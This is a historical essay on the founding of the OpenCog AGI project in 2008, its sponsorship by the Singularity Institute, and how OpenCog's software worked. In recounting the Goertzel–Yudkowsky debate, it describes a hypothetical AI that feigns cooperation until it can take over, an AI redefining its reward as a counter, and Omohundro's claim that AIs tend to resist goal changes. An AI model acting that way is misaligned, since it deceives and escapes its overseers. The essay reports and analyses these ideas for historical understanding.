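# The founding of OpenCog in 2008 and its sponsorship by the Singularity Institute

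## Goertzel and the Singularity Institute before 2008

OpenCog is an open-source software project that aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and reason across many domains as people do, rather than perform one task such as playing chess. It started in 2008 with money and staff from Novamente, the company of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, and from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a small American nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They were odd partners, because Goertzel wanted to build an AGI as soon as he could raise the money, while SIAI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had come to think that anyone who built one without a worked-out theory of its goals would probably kill everybody. Yudkowsky had told Goertzel this more than once.

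### AGI, Friendly AI and hard takeoff

Much of the argument between the two men took place on SL4, a mailing list for people who expected machines to overtake human intelligence. Goertzel defined general intelligence roughly as the ability to solve many kinds of hard problems in many kinds of complicated settings. A correspondent quoted this definition back to him in *Patterns and intelligence*, an SL4 message of April 2002. Goertzel added that evolution has a kind of general intelligence by this definition, but it uses far too many resources, and a human brain accomplishes much more with the same space and time.

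Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's term for advanced AI whose designers have given it goals that stay good for humans, even as it improves itself. Suppose programmers reward a system whenever it sees a smiling face, assuming that smiles mean happy people. While the system is weak, it earns its reward by pleasing people. Once it is strong enough, it can earn far more by tiling the galaxy with tiny smiley faces, in Yudkowsky's image, which leaves no room for people. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard, in *Reply to AIRisk*, objected that this image contradicts itself, since a machine clever enough to control a galaxy must be clever enough to tell a tiny smiley from a human face. It probably could, but a reward for smiles gives it no reason to favor the human face.

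A hard takeoff is a very fast rise from roughly human-level AI to vastly superhuman AI through self-improvement, which leaves people little time to step in. In May 2003 Goertzel argued that the whole safety debate depended on how likely this was. Some people, he wrote in a passage that Hibbard (2003) quoted in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, thought a hard takeoff reasonably likely, given a radical insight in AI design and a lucky run of self-improvement in one system. Others expected a soft takeoff, a gradual approach to true AI. The speed matters because programmers can correct a young AI that goes wrong if the rise is gradual, which makes learning by doing a sensible plan. If the rise takes weeks, they have to get the design right before anyone switches it on.

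### SIAI from 2000 to 2007

Yudkowsky founded SIAI in 2000 with funding from Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its purpose at the time was to make AI arrive sooner and so bring about the "Singularity" in its name, the moment when intelligence greater than human begins to remake the world. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an online chronology, lists early projects that fit this aim: a "Plan to Singularity" and Flare, a new programming language meant to help create a superhuman AI.

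Yudkowsky changed his mind in stages. By 2000 he was already writing about how to make an AI friendly, but he treated this as one more part of a job he meant to do at full speed. By his own account, the main change came in late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) described looking back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and seeing what they would have done, if they were coherent enough to do anything. He had built careful arguments for pressing ahead without full knowledge, but he now saw that a risk could kill him even if he had a good argument for taking it. He concluded that, given his earlier ignorance, he could safely have said only that he would not proceed until he knew it was safe.

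That essay is a memoir he wrote six years after the event to teach a lesson, so hindsight may have made his conversion seem neater than it was. It is still useful as an account of how other people in the field saw such a stance. He wrote that a researcher who said "I'm not ready to write code" lost nearly all his standing among AGI people, who respected working programs, or at least a start-up that would write some once it had funding. Some people told him that a pause for safety would only let more careless projects win. He thought they could vividly imagine a rival beating them but could not really imagine their own mistake killing six billion people.

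Tyler Emerson became SIAI's executive director in 2004 and held the job until 2009. He introduced himself in the institute's bulletin, *The SIAI Voice*, whose masthead described SIAI as "a nonprofit and community for humane AI research" (Emerson 2004). In those years SIAI moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, gained the investor Peter Thiel as a donor and started the Singularity Summit, an annual public conference. Thiel, Yudkowsky and the inventor Ray Kurzweil launched the first summit at Stanford University in 2006. Its speakers included the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the environmental writer Bill McKibben.

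By the summer of 2007, SIAI's stated goals were to advance the science of safe advanced AI, help the public understand what such AI would mean for society, and educate students who might work on it. Emerson listed these goals in his announcement of *The Singularity Summit 2007*, and under the first he included research grants and fellowships as well as SIAI's own research and development. These goals were broader than Yudkowsky's private programme of working out the theory first, and they left room for other people's projects. Goertzel spoke at that year's Summit.

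### Webmind and Novamente

Goertzel came to AI from mathematics. He earned a doctorate at Temple University in Philadelphia, taught in the United States, New Zealand and Australia, and wrote several books on the mind as a complex system. In the late 1990s he co-founded Webmind to build a thinking machine, and served as its chief technology officer. The company employed up to 130 people but ran out of money after the dot-com bubble burst. According to Goertzel, the AGI was almost complete by then and the failure was mainly financial, but nobody could check this because the system was never finished.

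Novamente was the next attempt, on a much smaller budget. Its software stored knowledge as a network of nodes and links, each with numbers for how likely a statement was to be true and how much attention the system should give it at that moment. Two main learning methods worked on this network. A form of probabilistic logic drew uncertain conclusions from uncertain premises, and an evolutionary search bred small programs and kept the ones that did well.

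In December 2004 Goertzel posted part of a draft book about the design to SL4. In *Artificial General Intelligence Research - Help Wanted*, Goertzel (2004) responded to early readers' complaints. Some found the design too complicated, with too many parts that could go wrong. He agreed that it was complicated, but said he had not found a simpler one that didn't look plainly unworkable, and that the brain is complicated too. Others thought that logic and evolutionary search could not be enough and that some deeper learning method must be missing. He allowed that this was possible, but thought it depended on whether a tighter coupling of the two methods would let the evolutionary search learn programs of 500 to 1,000 nodes. If it would, he was almost sure that nothing else was needed. Still others disliked how much he had programmed in by hand, and he replied that the brain seems to have a lot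 built in as well.

All of these complaints are about whether Novamente would work. None is about what it would do if it did.

The post also discussed money. Novamente depended on small businesses that used pieces of the system for narrow commercial jobs, which Goertzel called "not the right way to build a thinking machine". The next milestone, planned for the end of 2005, was a version of Novamente that would control a body in a simulated world, where it could talk with other agents and handle objects. A related nonprofit, the Artificial General Intelligence Research Institute, was trying to raise $80,000 to reach it. Goertzel thought the job required a full-time team, and a group that had to appeal for $80,000 was far from able to pay one. The plan was to start with something like a baby and teach it through experience, which a simulation could provide without a robot. By September 2007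 the plan had grown to include commercial online worlds such as *Second Life*, and the BBC was reporting on it.

### The argument before the partnership

Goertzel and Yudkowsky had been reading each other's work since at least 2000. Around October of that year, Yudkowsky wrote in a mailing-list thread on "friendly AI" research that Goertzel had read one of his design documents and that they had traded comments on SL4. They were putting off a fuller discussion until Yudkowsky had read the new papers on Webmind. He already saw a difference between their views, because Goertzel seemed to him to picture an AI that grew smarter slowly and stayed within a human economy. Yudkowsky hoped to persuade him that a very rapid rise in intelligence was more likely, or at least that it made sense to design for one anyway.

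Goertzel admired Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length treatment of the problem from 2001. As chief technology officer of Webmind, he endorsed it in its front matter as "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years", but he did not think it solved the problem. In emails to Yudkowsky reprinted on his web log, *Quasiperiodic Ben-blather*, Goertzel (2001) accepted that AIs would probably be free of much human aggression and jealousy but argued that their friendliness would not last. He reasoned that because computing resources are finite and AIs can copy themselves with changes, some kinds of AI would spread at the expense of others. He had learned from experiments with genetic algorithms, which imitate natural selection in software, that where such a process starts matters little, because the population ends up wherever the broadest range of starting points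 leads. If a broader range led to indifference toward humans than to warmth, AIs would eventually become indifferent. They would come to find one another more interesting than people, and kindness to humans might sink to "number 5,347 on their priority list".

Yudkowsky replied that a Friendly AI would not obviously want to copy itself, and that if it did copy itself, it would have every reason to keep its goals intact in the copies. Goertzel accepted that this would hold for the first generation of copies but doubted that it would still hold by the ninety-ninth.

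So in 2001 Goertzel was more pessimistic than Yudkowsky about whether good goals would hold, but he did not share Yudkowsky's alarm. He told another correspondent that month that the things he valued most in humanity were intelligence, love, compassion and creativity, and that he expected them to continue in other forms of life. "I don't see human-ness itself as a virtue", he wrote. Someone who believes that can consider a future in which people gradually stop mattering a risk worth taking, whereas Yudkowsky wanted to prevent it.

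They kept working together where they could. Yudkowsky (2002) wrote a chapter, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, for a collection that Goertzel was editing with his colleague Cassio Pennachin. The chapter set out Yudkowsky's own theory of how a mind is put together.

The tone between Goertzel and Yudkowsky sharpened after Yudkowsky became more cautious. In a long email exchange from the Novamente years, Yudkowsky summarized Goertzel's plan as he understood it, which was that an informal sense of AI morality was enough to begin with and the programmers would learn the rest by raising a young AI. Goertzel replied that this was almost right but made him sound too certain. He was open to needing a systematic theory, but he did not know yet whether one was necessary and expected to find out by experimenting. He also doubted that anyone could write such a theory with what people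 then understood about AGI.

Yudkowsky objected that without a theory, you cannot tell whether you need one. He described a programmer who believes that all morality comes down to enlightened self-interest, and who builds a perfectly selfish AI. While the AI is weak and depends on the programmer, it benefits from cooperating, so it cooperates, and every test confirms the programmer's theory. When it becomes strong enough that it no longer benefits from cooperating, it keeps saying the right things until it can take over, so the experiments never give any warning.

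Goertzel agreed that this could happen, but he had found nothing in Yudkowsky's published work that gave even a rough estimate of how likely it was. Yudkowsky admitted this, and said his conclusion rested on a theory he had not written down and could not explain in anything shorter than a book. This was a weakness in his case, because he was asking Goertzel to take his word that disaster was the likely result. The scenario itself shows only that a promising experiment can mislead, though that is a serious point against learning as you go.

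In January 2005 Yudkowsky wrote that if Novamente succeeded, "we all die". In *Technical definitions of FAI*, a message sent to SL4 on 21 January, Yudkowsky (2005) described what he wanted in place of Goertzel's approach. He asked for an invariant, a property that one can prove the AI will keep each time it rewrites itself. The AI would check its own code against this property. A proof alone would not be enough, because one can prove the wrong thing. His example was an AI that provably maximises the reward it receives through a big green button. It might redefine the reward as an internal counter and increase it forever, and the theorem would still hold. Or it might do what its designers had specified and reshape the whole future to keep the button pressed, without regard for human lives.

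He therefore wanted a method, which could itself be proved correct, for turning what the programmers meant into the property that the AI would keep. The AI would review the entire process that had produced it, including its fallible programmers, and report anything a human would call a mistake. He admitted that he did not know how to do this. Goertzel had a detailed design but no such proof. Yudkowsky could state what a proof would have to cover, but he had neither the proof nor a design to apply it to.

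### Director of Research

SIAI made Goertzel its Director of Research some time in the next three years. He held the title by February 2008, but the month of the appointment is uncertain. The Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Ben Goertzel*, by the pseudonymous radical_negative_one, dates it to 2008. UMBC ebiquity's *Ben Goertzel*, a profile at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, suggests roughly the same date, since it mentions the SIAI post along with OpenCog and a conference still to come in 2009.

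One source weakly suggests an earlier start. Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Ben Goertzel*, an undated biography, also lists him as SIAI's Director of Research, but it describes Novamente as a maker of question-answering software and omits virtual worlds, which were the company's public face by the autumn of 2007. That could place the appointment in 2007 or before. But someone could equally have added the new title to an old paragraph, as often happens with such biographies, so this evidence is too weak to outweigh the 2008 dates.

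## The launch of OpenCog in 2008 and what the Institute paid for

The best evidence for when Goertzel became Director of Research is *Open Source AI*, a paper that Hibbard, a critic of SIAI, wrote for a workshop in March 2008. Hibbard put the appointment in early 2007. He was writing about a year after the event, so his date is more reliable than the 2008 date in later profiles. Goertzel had therefore probably held the title for most of a year before SIAI paid anyone to work on OpenCog.

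The payments began in January 2008. According to *The Open Cognition Project*, the front page of OpenCog's wiki, SIAI funded Gustavo Gama, a systems programmer, to work on OpenCog full-time and Joel Pitt, an AI developer and doctoral student, to work on it part-time. The page credits SIAI and Novamente as founding sponsors, with SIAI giving mainly money and Novamente mainly staff and other resources. Novamente also gave its code, some of which dated back to 2002.

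### The date of the launch

Tyler Emerson told supporters of the Singularity Institute (SIAI) about the project on 28 February, in the *February 2008 Update* (2008). He called OpenCog a "long term initiative" that would give people a shared set of software for building "beneficial" AGI. Goertzel would lead the project, and David Hart, SIAI's Director of Open Source Projects, would help him manage it. Emerson wrote that SIAI had set no date for a first release, and he asked volunteers to join a discussion group so that the team would know who was interested when the software was ready.

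Yet the date usually given for OpenCog's release is 21 January 2008, more than five weeks before this announcement. That date comes from revision 2 in the project's code repository, in which a programmer named Senna checked in a "Code baseline".

Nobody outside the team could have downloaded that baseline in January, almost certainly, because the code was then on a server belonging to Vetta Labs, a software company that worked with Novamente. On 18 May Hart (2008), in *preparing to move opencog to public VCS*, proposed copying it to Launchpad, a public site for open-source projects. ("VCS" stands for version control system, the software that runs a repository.) He wanted this done by Friday 23 May because students in Google's Summer of Code programme were due to start the following Monday. Gama (2008), under the same title, reported on 20 May that he had finished the copy after adding the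 licence and copyright notices. The change that added those notices is revision 636 in the file listing of OpenCog's repository. The January entry therefore came more than 600 revisions before the code went public, and the copy included that earlier history.

The project began in January 2008, SIAI announced it on 28 February, and the public could get the code from about 20 May. In March the team was aiming to release the Framework in the second half of the year, but it was still struggling to get the program to build. The project's server compiled the code automatically and emailed the result to the developers, and the mailing-list index of OpenCog shows eight days of failures before the first success on 28 March. In January 2009, *Project details for OpenCog* (ferrouswheel, 2009), a listing on a machine-learning site, still gave the version as "pre-1.0".

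### The Framework and OpenCog Prime

Hart and Goertzel presented their plan in March 2008 at AGI-08, the first Conference on Artificial General Intelligence, in Memphis. *OpenCog: A Software Framework for Integrative Artificial General Intelligence* described the OpenCog Framework, a set of libraries on which different AI programs could run together, and a starter collection of such programs. The framework does roughly what an operating system does for ordinary software, and a researcher who rejected Goertzel's theory of the mind could still use it. Emerson promised that after version 1.0 the project would welcome new and replacement components, including whole rival designs.

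OpenCog Prime is Goertzel's own design for an AGI, which he meant to build on the Framework. It drew heavily on the design that Novamente had been developing since 2001, according to a developer's post collected by Open Hub, a site that tracks open-source projects. In *Wiki material from Vettatech to Opencog.org?*, Goertzel (2008) said in May that he would move large parts of Novamente's documentation to OpenCog when he got the chance.

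The distinction matters for understanding SIAI's sponsorship because the Framework was a set of general tools, while Prime followed the approach that Yudkowsky had said would kill everyone if it worked. In practice the two were hard to separate. The project's leaders described Prime as the Framework's reference implementation, the standard example of how to use it, and expected Prime's roadmap to influence the Framework's. Most of the programs that ran on the Framework in 2008 also came from Goertzel's circle.

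### How the software worked

OpenCog's central component, the AtomSpace, holds knowledge in the computer's memory as a network of nodes and links, much as Novamente's software did. The developers called the nodes and links atoms. One node might stand for "ball" and another for "toy", with a link recording that balls are usually toys. The scheduler, called the CogServer, repeatedly runs a set of small programs called MindAgents, each of which reads from the AtomSpace and writes its results back. One MindAgent can therefore use another's results, even if the two work on quite different principles. Goertzel had been arguing since Novamente that a mind needs this kind of cooperation between methods.

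RelEx converted English sentences into a form the AtomSpace could store. Given "The dog chased the ball", it would identify the dog as the chaser and the ball as the thing chased, so other programs could reason about the event without parsing grammar.

Moshe Looks wrote MOSES, which used an evolutionary search, like the one in Novamente, to find small programs. It rewrote programs into a standard form to avoid testing two versions that did the same thing. MOSES had its own project page and licence. In March 2009, the developers were still discussing how to fit it into OpenCog in the thread *MOSES integrated*, which included Looks and Pennachin (2009).

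Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) did the reasoning. In ordinary logic, if all A are B and all B are C, then all A are C. PLN does the same with "most" in place of "all", and calculates how strong the conclusion should be. Suppose the system controls a dog in a virtual world and has to judge whether the dog can carry a ball. It starts with the information that 90% of balls are toys, 80% of toys are light enough to carry, 20% of all objects are toys, and 30% of all objects are light enough.

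In a hypothetical set of 1,000 objects, 200 are toys, and 160 of the toys, or 80%, are light enough. Altogether, 300 objects are light enough, so the other 140 must be among the 800 that are not toys, which makes 17.5% of them. If 90 out of 100 balls are toys, 80% of those, or 72, should be light enough. Of the ten balls that are not toys, 17.5%, or 1.75, should be light enough. The total is 73.75 out of 100, or 0.7375.

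PLN's deduction rule does this in one step. Write A for balls, B for toys and C for things light enough to carry, and let s stand for the strength of a link:

s(A→C) = s(A→B) × s(B→C) + (1 − s(A→B)) × (P(C) − P(B) × s(B→C)) / (1 − P(B))

With the numbers above, this is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (0.3 − 0.16) / 0.8 = 0.7375.

The rule assumes that toy balls are as likely to be light as other toys, and that non-toy balls are as likely to be light as other non-toys. The four starting numbers do not guarantee this. The example has 40 heavy toys, and if all of them are balls, and the ten non-toy balls are heavy too, only 50 of the 100 balls are light. At the other extreme, all 100 are. So 0.7375 is a sensible guess when the system has no other information about balls. PLN keeps a separate confidence value for each conclusion, which matters more as guesses are based on earlier guesses.

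A network with 10,000 links offers nearly 100 million ordered pairs of links for the system to try to combine, and most of the results would be useless. To narrow the search, OpenCog treated attention as a kind of money. Each atom had a short-term importance and a long-term importance. According to a developer's 2008 post on Open Hub, in every cycle one MindAgent paid "wages" in both kinds of importance to atoms that other programs were using, and collected "rent" from atoms. An atom that no program used therefore lost importance. The balances helped steer PLN toward promising material and helped the system decide what to forget.

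Importance could also spread between atoms through HebbianLinks, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, which connected atoms that tended to be important at the same time. One program passed short-term importance along these links, so that when "ball" became important, "dog" might too. A second program adjusted the links with experience. The posts explain this mechanism but do not give any test of whether it made the system reason better.

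### What SIAI's money bought

On 18 May Hart told the other developers to put SIAI's copyright notice on recent original work by Pitt, Gama and Senna, because SIAI had funded it, and Novamente's on everything else. SIAI had therefore paid for at least some of Senna's work, although the wiki mentions only Pitt and Gama. Senna was probably the Andre Senna who wrote a paper with Goertzel and others for AGI-08 on teaching virtual animals in *Second Life*. If so, some of SIAI's money went to someone who already worked with Goertzel.

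Much of these programmers' work was maintenance. Gama overhauled the build system, removed bundled software that belonged elsewhere and moved the code to its public repository. In the spring he and Senna worked with another developer, Linas Vepstas, to clear out what one post called "crufty and embarrassing bits". Pitt was almost certainly the developer who wrote the attention system, since he was discussing its Hebbian part on the mailing list in April. SIAI's money thus went mainly into making a company's private code usable by outsiders, and also into one new part of the AI, the attention system. None of the work that Hart listed was research on how to keep an AGI's goals safe.

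SIAI also publicized the project. Hart (2008) wrote in *OpenCog Planet Blog, GSoC post, new lists, daily reports to opencog-dev* that Goertzel had asked him to announce the accepted summer students on SIAI's blog. Hart was also having the developers' daily progress reports copied to a public mailing list, with Goertzel's consent. Pitt agreed to write two blog posts a week.

It is hard to say how much the institute spent on OpenCog. *SIAI* (2011), an examination of the institute's tax filings, breaks spending down into broad headings such as officers' pay, contracts and programmes, and gives no figure for OpenCog. For 2008, the institute filed the short version of the tax form, which asks for less detail than the full version it had used for the previous three years. The examination found that the institute took in more than it spent in every year from 2002 to 2009 except 2008. The 2008 shortfall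 appeared to come from spending a surplus left over from 2007, when three donors, Peter Thiel, Brian Cartmell and Robert Zahra, had given $323,000 between them.

One full-time programmer and one part-time programmer probably cost at least tens of thousands of dollars a year, which would have been a noticeable expense for an organization of this size. But it would be wrong to blame the deficit on OpenCog, because Yudkowsky's salary rose by 20% in 2008, and SIAI also ran a Singularity Summit and started a summer intern programme that year. The examination's list of milestones for 2008 includes the Summit and the interns but not OpenCog. The compiler says the list is incomplete, so the omission proves little, but it suggests that by 2011 an interested outsider could study the institute's record without coming across the project.

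### The safety notice and the case for openness

Emerson's newsletter also had a short notice headed "OpenCog Safety". He wrote that the ethical and social issues of open-source AGI deserved serious analysis and that SIAI's staff and colleagues were heavily involved in that analysis, but he named no one and gave no results. His main reassurance was that OpenCog's early software would "fall extremely short of AGI", so the project would face the deeper ethical issues in practice only later, even if it was highly successful.

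He was plainly right about the early software, which the team could not yet reliably compile. But waiting is a weaker plan than it sounds, because publication cannot be undone. If OpenCog started to look dangerous, the team could stop releasing new versions, but anyone with a copy of the last one could keep developing it. The licence Hart chose, the Affero General Public License, would not stop them. It requires people to share their changes if they distribute the program or let others use a modified version over a network, but it does not restrict what they use it for. In a hard takeoff, there might be no time to stop them by other means.

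Emerson pointed to Hibbard, who was due to speak at the workshop after AGI-08, for the argument in favour of openness. The choice was surprising because Hibbard had been attacking SIAI for years. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) had argued that rich companies and governments would own the most powerful AIs and give them goals that served their owners. He thought only a strong public movement and government regulation could make them do otherwise, and he accused SIAI of neglecting politics.

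His 2008 paper applied the same concern to source code. The people who design and pay for a superhuman AI will in effect be acting for all of humanity, whether they want to or not, because everyone will have to live with the result. People who act for others are tempted to serve themselves, and here the temptation would be enormous. The usual remedy is to let the public see what the people acting for it are doing, which for an AI means publishing the design.

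Hibbard also argued that openness would help people find mistakes. He doubted that Yudkowsky could ever prove that an AI would stay friendly. The AI researcher Shane Legg had argued that nobody can prove what an AI will achieve in the physical world, and Yudkowsky had replied that he wanted to prove only that its intentions would last. Hibbard answered that the same limit applies to intentions, because they too have to be carried out in the physical world. If there can be no guarantee, he argued, the next best thing is for as many intelligent people as possible to look for flaws. Even if a proof is possible, mathematical proofs often contain errors, and publication is the best way to catch them.

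His objection to the proof goes too far. Engineers who prove a program correct normally assume that the hardware works as specified, and a proof that relies on this assumption can still rule out many errors. But his practical point is sound, because a small team can easily miss a mistake in its own proof, or prove the wrong thing, as Yudkowsky himself had warned with his example of the green button.

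A more serious problem is that finding a flaw does not fix it. Even if many outsiders spotted a fatal error in an open design, one careless group could still run it. Hibbard recognized that open code might help malicious or incompetent people build harmful AIs. He argued that competent people with good intentions should build theirs first and use them to prevent the harmful ones. He expected democratic governments to win such a race because they control far more technology than anyone else. He also expected gradual progress up to human level, then perhaps years or decades more before an explosive rise in intelligence. His case for openness therefore depended on a soft takeoff, as did Goertzel's plan to learn by experiment.

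He also drew on his experience of releasing Vis5D, a system for displaying data in three dimensions, as open source in 1989. None of his fears about the release had come true, and the people who gathered around Vis5D were generous and helpful. This is good evidence about open-source communities but weak evidence about AGI, because a data-display program cannot do much harm in the wrong hands. Emerson made the opposing point in the newsletter itself, writing that openness carried obvious risks as the system's intelligence increased. He expected this to be a major subject at the workshop.

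The speakers there included Steve Omohundro, whose activities SIAI reported under "Leadership News" in the same newsletter. His paper, *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that AI systems with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves, resist changes to their goals and acquire resources, unless their designers took care to prevent it. Hart and Goertzel presented OpenCog at the same workshop. By the following January, the project's public description included "developing tools and protocols for AGI safety" among its long-term aims, but the components it listed still included no safety tools, only the knowledge store, the scheduler, the learning and reasoning programs and their interfaces.

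## Summer of Code, Goertzel's role and the end of the sponsorship, 2008 to 2010

In the summer of 2008 eleven students joined the few programmers whom SIAI and Novamente were paying to work on OpenCog. Google paid the students through Google Summer of Code, a programme in which students spend three months writing open-source software under a mentor. Vepstas (2009) recalled in *Google Summer of Code 2009*, a notice inviting linguists to the next year's programme, that OpenCog had received 70 proposals for the eleven places. He described many of them as mediocre and many as great.

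### The students of 2008

Goertzel reported on the summer in *OpenCog and GSoC*, posted on Google's open-source blog on 6 November 2008. He thought the best projects were "summer sized chunks", small enough to finish and useful on their own, but still part of the larger design. Some students worked on OpenBiomind, a sister project for analysing biological data.

Filip Maric's work impressed him most. Maric replaced the core of the link parser, an open-source program that RelEx used to work out the grammar of English sentences. In the link parser, each word can link only to certain kinds of words on its left or right, and a parse is a set of links that meets every word's requirements. Maric expressed the search for a parse as a Boolean satisfiability problem, a list of conditions on statements that can only be true or false. He then used a solver, a general program that looks for a combination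 of true and false values that meets every condition.

For the two articles in "The dog chased the ball", the solver must decide whether each of three statements is true: (A) the first "the" belongs to "dog", (B) the first "the" belongs to "ball", and (C) the second "the" belongs to "ball". Each article needs a noun somewhere to its right, and each noun can take only one article. The second "the" has only "ball" to its right, so C is true. "Ball" can't take another article, so B is false. The first "the" still needs a noun, so A is true. A full parse involves many more statements, because most words can play several roles, but the solver handles them in the same way.

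According to Goertzel, Maric's parser found the best parses of a sentence faster than the old one did, though he gave no timings. He cared more that the method might later combine grammar with meaning. In "She ate the pasta with a fork", grammar alone allows the fork to be part of the dish. In principle, a programmer could add a condition about what forks are for to the same list, and the solver would take it into account. Nobody had done this yet. The parser still needed a couple more months of work, and Maric had resumed work on it and planned to continue until the end of the year.

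Cesar Maracondes worked with Joel Pitt to move PLN, the probabilistic reasoning system, from a proprietary codebase into OpenCog. Goertzel's design depended on PLN, so until the move was complete, outsiders had OpenCog without its main method of reasoning. The two men had to settle many software design questions to fit the old code into the new system. In November Goertzel wrote that they had made a lot of progress, which suggests that they had not finished.

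By about then, enough of PLN worked for Pitt to test it. According to a post in Open Hub's feed of the OpenCog blog, he took pairs of words that a program had found to be associated in ordinary text and had PLN infer indirect associations from them. If "ball" goes with "dog" and "dog" goes with "leash", for example, PLN can infer a weaker connection between "ball" and "leash". He used very simple data and PLN's older formulas. The test was a reasonable check that the rules ran in OpenCog, but too simple to show whether PLN could reason usefully about language.

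Goertzel also singled out two OpenBiomind projects. Bhavesh Sanghvi built a graphical interface, because many biologists will not use a program that requires typing commands. Paul Cao added a way to find which measurements in a data set matter, such as which genes distinguish sick patients from healthy ones. His program repeatedly discarded the least useful measurements, and combined this with OpenBiomind's existing method of finding which ones mattered across many models. Goertzel thought the results on real data seemed good.

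These were sensible summer projects, and at least two gave OpenCog something it needed. None of the four dealt with keeping an AGI's goals safe. Yet SIAI was apparently the official host, since the OpenCog blog announced in 2009 that Google had selected SIAI "again" as a mentoring organization.

### Nine places in 2009

For the second summer, OpenCog's projects ran as part of SIAI's entry in the programme. About 50 students applied, and Google paid for nine. Goertzel (2009) told the applicants that 20 to 25 of the proposals deserved funding and named seven rejected students he had badly wanted to take. The choice depended partly on which mentors were free and on avoiding duplicate projects. Three of the nine had already made significant contributions to OpenCog or RelEx, and he advised anyone hoping to get in the following year to start contributing code.

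One of the nine, Joel Lehman, planned to extend MOSES, the evolutionary program search, to evolve recurrent neural networks, which feed their output back in as input and so keep some memory of what came before. Ruiting Lian would work on generating English sentences with RelEx and the link parser, roughly the reverse of what RelEx already did. David Kilgore planned to let programmers use OpenCog from Python, which would make it easier for newcomers to use.

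At the end of the programme, Goertzel asked each student to write 8 to 15 lines on their goals and achievements for a final report that he and Pitt had to submit to Google. It is unclear how many of the nine projects succeeded or how much of their code OpenCog kept.

Goertzel told the applicants in his message that he wished he could pay the rejected students outside the Google programme, but "the economy is crappy as we all know". The stipend that year was $4,500, so paying the seven he had named would have cost $31,500. He signed the message as SIAI's Director of Research, and this was the only research he directed, but he evidently did not expect SIAI to provide the money.

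### From Emerson to Vassar

SIAI had changed leaders a couple of months earlier. On 16 February 2009, Michael Vassar introduced himself to supporters as the new president in MIRI's *Introducing Myself* (2009). He had been taking over management "over the last few weeks", which puts the handover in late January or early February, and he asked people to contact him instead of Tyler Emerson. Vassar had studied biochemistry and business and had just left a music licensing company he founded. He had also spent more than ten years thinking about the dangers of new technology and had co-written an analysis of the risks of advanced nanotechnology.

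Vassar described his research plans in some detail but did not mention OpenCog or Goertzel. He wanted to publish more work that would improve people's thinking about advanced AI and its safety, and cited Yudkowsky's two chapters in *Global Catastrophic Risks* as a model. SIAI staff and colleagues were finishing a program to help people check whether their technology forecasts were consistent with one another. Vassar also planned to survey experts on when advanced AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be, recruit more research fellows, and give grants to outside scholars such as Shane Legg.

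The new president's letter of introduction described SIAI's research without mentioning OpenCog, which SIAI had helped start a year before, or Goertzel, who held the title of Director of Research. Omissions may not mean much, especially in a letter of introduction, but these fit the account that Goertzel (2010) gave in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, a blog post mostly about his disagreement with SIAI over safety. He wrote that SIAI's relationship with OpenCog "diminished substantially" when Emerson passed the leadership to Vassar, and that SIAI decided OpenCog was no longer within its focus. He still credited SIAI with being instrumental in getting the project started.

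Goertzel did not say when the last payment came. His message to the summer applicants suggests that SIAI had no money for new OpenCog work by the spring of 2009, though it might still have been paying someone already on the project.

Lack of money is another possible explanation, since SIAI had run a deficit in 2008 and the economy was in recession. I doubt it was the main one.

*SIAI*, an examination of the Singularity Institute's tax filings, found that the institute spent less in 2009 than in 2008 and apparently got more done. The institute also reported a theft of $118,803 for 2009, but it discovered the theft only in November, long after Goertzel had told the applicants there was nothing for them.

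### What SIAI did instead

SIAI spent its money on other people. In 2009 it set up the Visiting Fellows Program, which brought in graduate and undergraduate students to write papers and talks. In February 2011, staff told the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) that the programme cost about $15,000 a month and that some fellows received $1,500 a month plus room and board. The cash portion was the same as a Summer of Code student's monthly earnings in 2009. The four full-time employees on the same list were Vassar, Yudkowsky, the researcher Anna Salamon and a chief operating officer, none of whom was employed to write AGI software.

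The fellows and staff wrote about risk and theory. Carl Shulman presented a paper on arms control and intelligence explosions (hard takeoffs) and co-wrote two others on machine ethics. Peter de Blanc, a visiting fellow, wrote a mathematical paper on expected utility for an idealized universal AI. Expected utility is the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Salamon gave talks on forecasting and on how to shape an intelligence explosion.

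Many of the fellows came through LessWrong, a website about reasoning that Yudkowsky started in February 2009 with his own essays. SIAI called it a key place for recruitment in a list of the year's achievements, quoted in *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. OpenCog found contributors through the useful code they sent in, while LessWrong attracted people who liked to argue about rationality and the future of AI, many of whom had learned about AI from Yudkowsky. An institute that recruited through LessWrong would have had fewer and fewer people who wanted to work on Goertzel's project, even without a formal decision to drop it.

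SIAI's official statements changed more slowly. Its tax filings for 2007 to 2009 gave its purpose as developing "safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence", along with supporting research and building a research community. Building an AGI was therefore still well within SIAI's stated purpose in the year its support for OpenCog shrank. The 2010 filing changed the aim to developing the "theory and particulars" of safe self-improving AI, and added the broader aim of helping humanity survive future technology. This wording suits the new work better, although "particulars" could still include building something.

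The published research programme, the Singularity Institute's *Research Areas* (2011), is harder to date. A blogger copied it from SIAI's website in April 2011. It put theory and tools in "Phase I" and left most AGI design and engineering to "Phase II". The theory included Yudkowsky's central problem, finding out when an AI's goals stay the same as it rewrites itself. It also included mathematically formalizing his idea of "coherent extrapolated volition", a way of giving an AI a top-level goal that represents what a whole population wants.

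Although this looks like a plan for an institute that had moved on from OpenCog, someone probably wrote it before OpenCog's launch, perhaps in 2007 when Goertzel became Director of Research. SIAI then left it on the website. It calls Novamente a proprietary design and doesn't mention OpenCog, even in a section on open-source projects that SIAI might adopt. Much of the rest reads like Goertzel's own list. It cites his work on how a young AGI might develop, recommends probabilistic logic networks and Moshe Looks's work on evolving programs, and proposes to test an AGI's ethics by watching how it treats other agents in a simulated world. If the plan does predate the launch, it is good evidence that SIAI once thought it could combine Goertzel's programme with Yudkowsky's, though poor evidence of why the sponsorship ended.

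### What the title meant

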